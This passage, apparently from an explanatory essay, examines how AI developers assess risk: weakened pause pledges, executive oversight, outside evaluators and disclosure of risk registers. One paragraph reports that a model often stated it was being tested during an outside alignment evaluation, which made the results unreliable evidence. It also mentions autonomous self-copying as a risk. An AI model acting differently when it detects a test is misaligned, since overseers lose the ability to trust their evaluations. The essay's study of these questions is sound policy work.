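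Companies have also loosened the rules that connect a review's findings to the decision to release a model. The institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel's findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting alternative.

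Companies have a reasonable case for taking competitors into account. If criminals can already use another company's unprotected model, withholding a similar one prevents little harm, just as blocking a request prevents little when the user can go elsewhere. But every company can make this argument by pointing to the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, even if every review were accurate and every company followed its own rules.

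A review also needs someone with the power to act on it. Most of the twelve companies scored 0% on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and seven scored 0% on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisers. It also says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

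To find out what its reviews achieve, a developer could write down its planned release date, safeguards and budget before each review and compare them with what it does afterwards. A single review that changes nothing may only confirm a good plan. But if useful reviews change the plan one time in five, the chance that twenty in a row would change nothing is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A developer with that record should suspect that its reviews are a formality. (Managers could cheat by planning something reckless and letting the review correct it, so an outsider should keep the plans.)

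### Outside reviewers

Developers have good reasons to list only the risks they can handle. Under the EU's Code of Practice, each systemic risk a company identifies means more work. In court, listing a risk and doing nothing about it looks worse than never listing it.

Some companies' rules for choosing risks have a similar effect. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the rules, OpenAI and Meta required a risk to be measurable and its harm to be either instant or irreversible, among other conditions. Together, these two requirements tend to exclude harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Requiring measurability is understandable, because it is hard to set a threshold for something nobody can measure.

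Cohere excluded the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves because it said research on their likelihood was immature. This is a weak reason, since research on a new risk will always be immature. But Cohere did state it, so others can dispute it. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out.

The law can lengthen the list of risks a company reviews. Anthropic's compliance document covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, both of which the EU's Code names. This is evidence that companies will include a risk when a regulator names it, but such rules don't help with risks that regulators haven't thought of.

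Outside assessors might do better on those, because they don't have to fix what they find. The EU's Code requires signatories to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. The companies' promises were weaker when Stelling and colleagues read them. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check of their safeguards against misuse, and both made it optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators found. The Future of Life Institute now credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits.

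An outside assessor who depends on the developer for the next contract may be nearly as reluctant as an employee to report bad news. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling thought that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. This is hard in a small field. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, then graded it, and G42 came third of the twelve. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. Jackson and colleagues also mention assigning evaluators to developers at random, which would give evaluators less to gain from pleasing a particular company.

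Using an independent assessor does not help if the test is unreliable. When Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it was being tested. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Outside assessors also see only what the developer shows them. They should get the system and its documentation first, then write their own list of risks before seeing the developer's risk register, for the same reason that assessors should look at a language model's suggestions last.

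The public can't see all of this, because a detailed scenario might help an attacker. Workshop participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving the details to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for developers who disclose a risk before they have a safeguard for it. A developer could deposit a dated copy of its full register with one of these bodies before each release or major test. After an accident, investigators could see whether the developer had listed the risk, what it had decided to do about it, and when.
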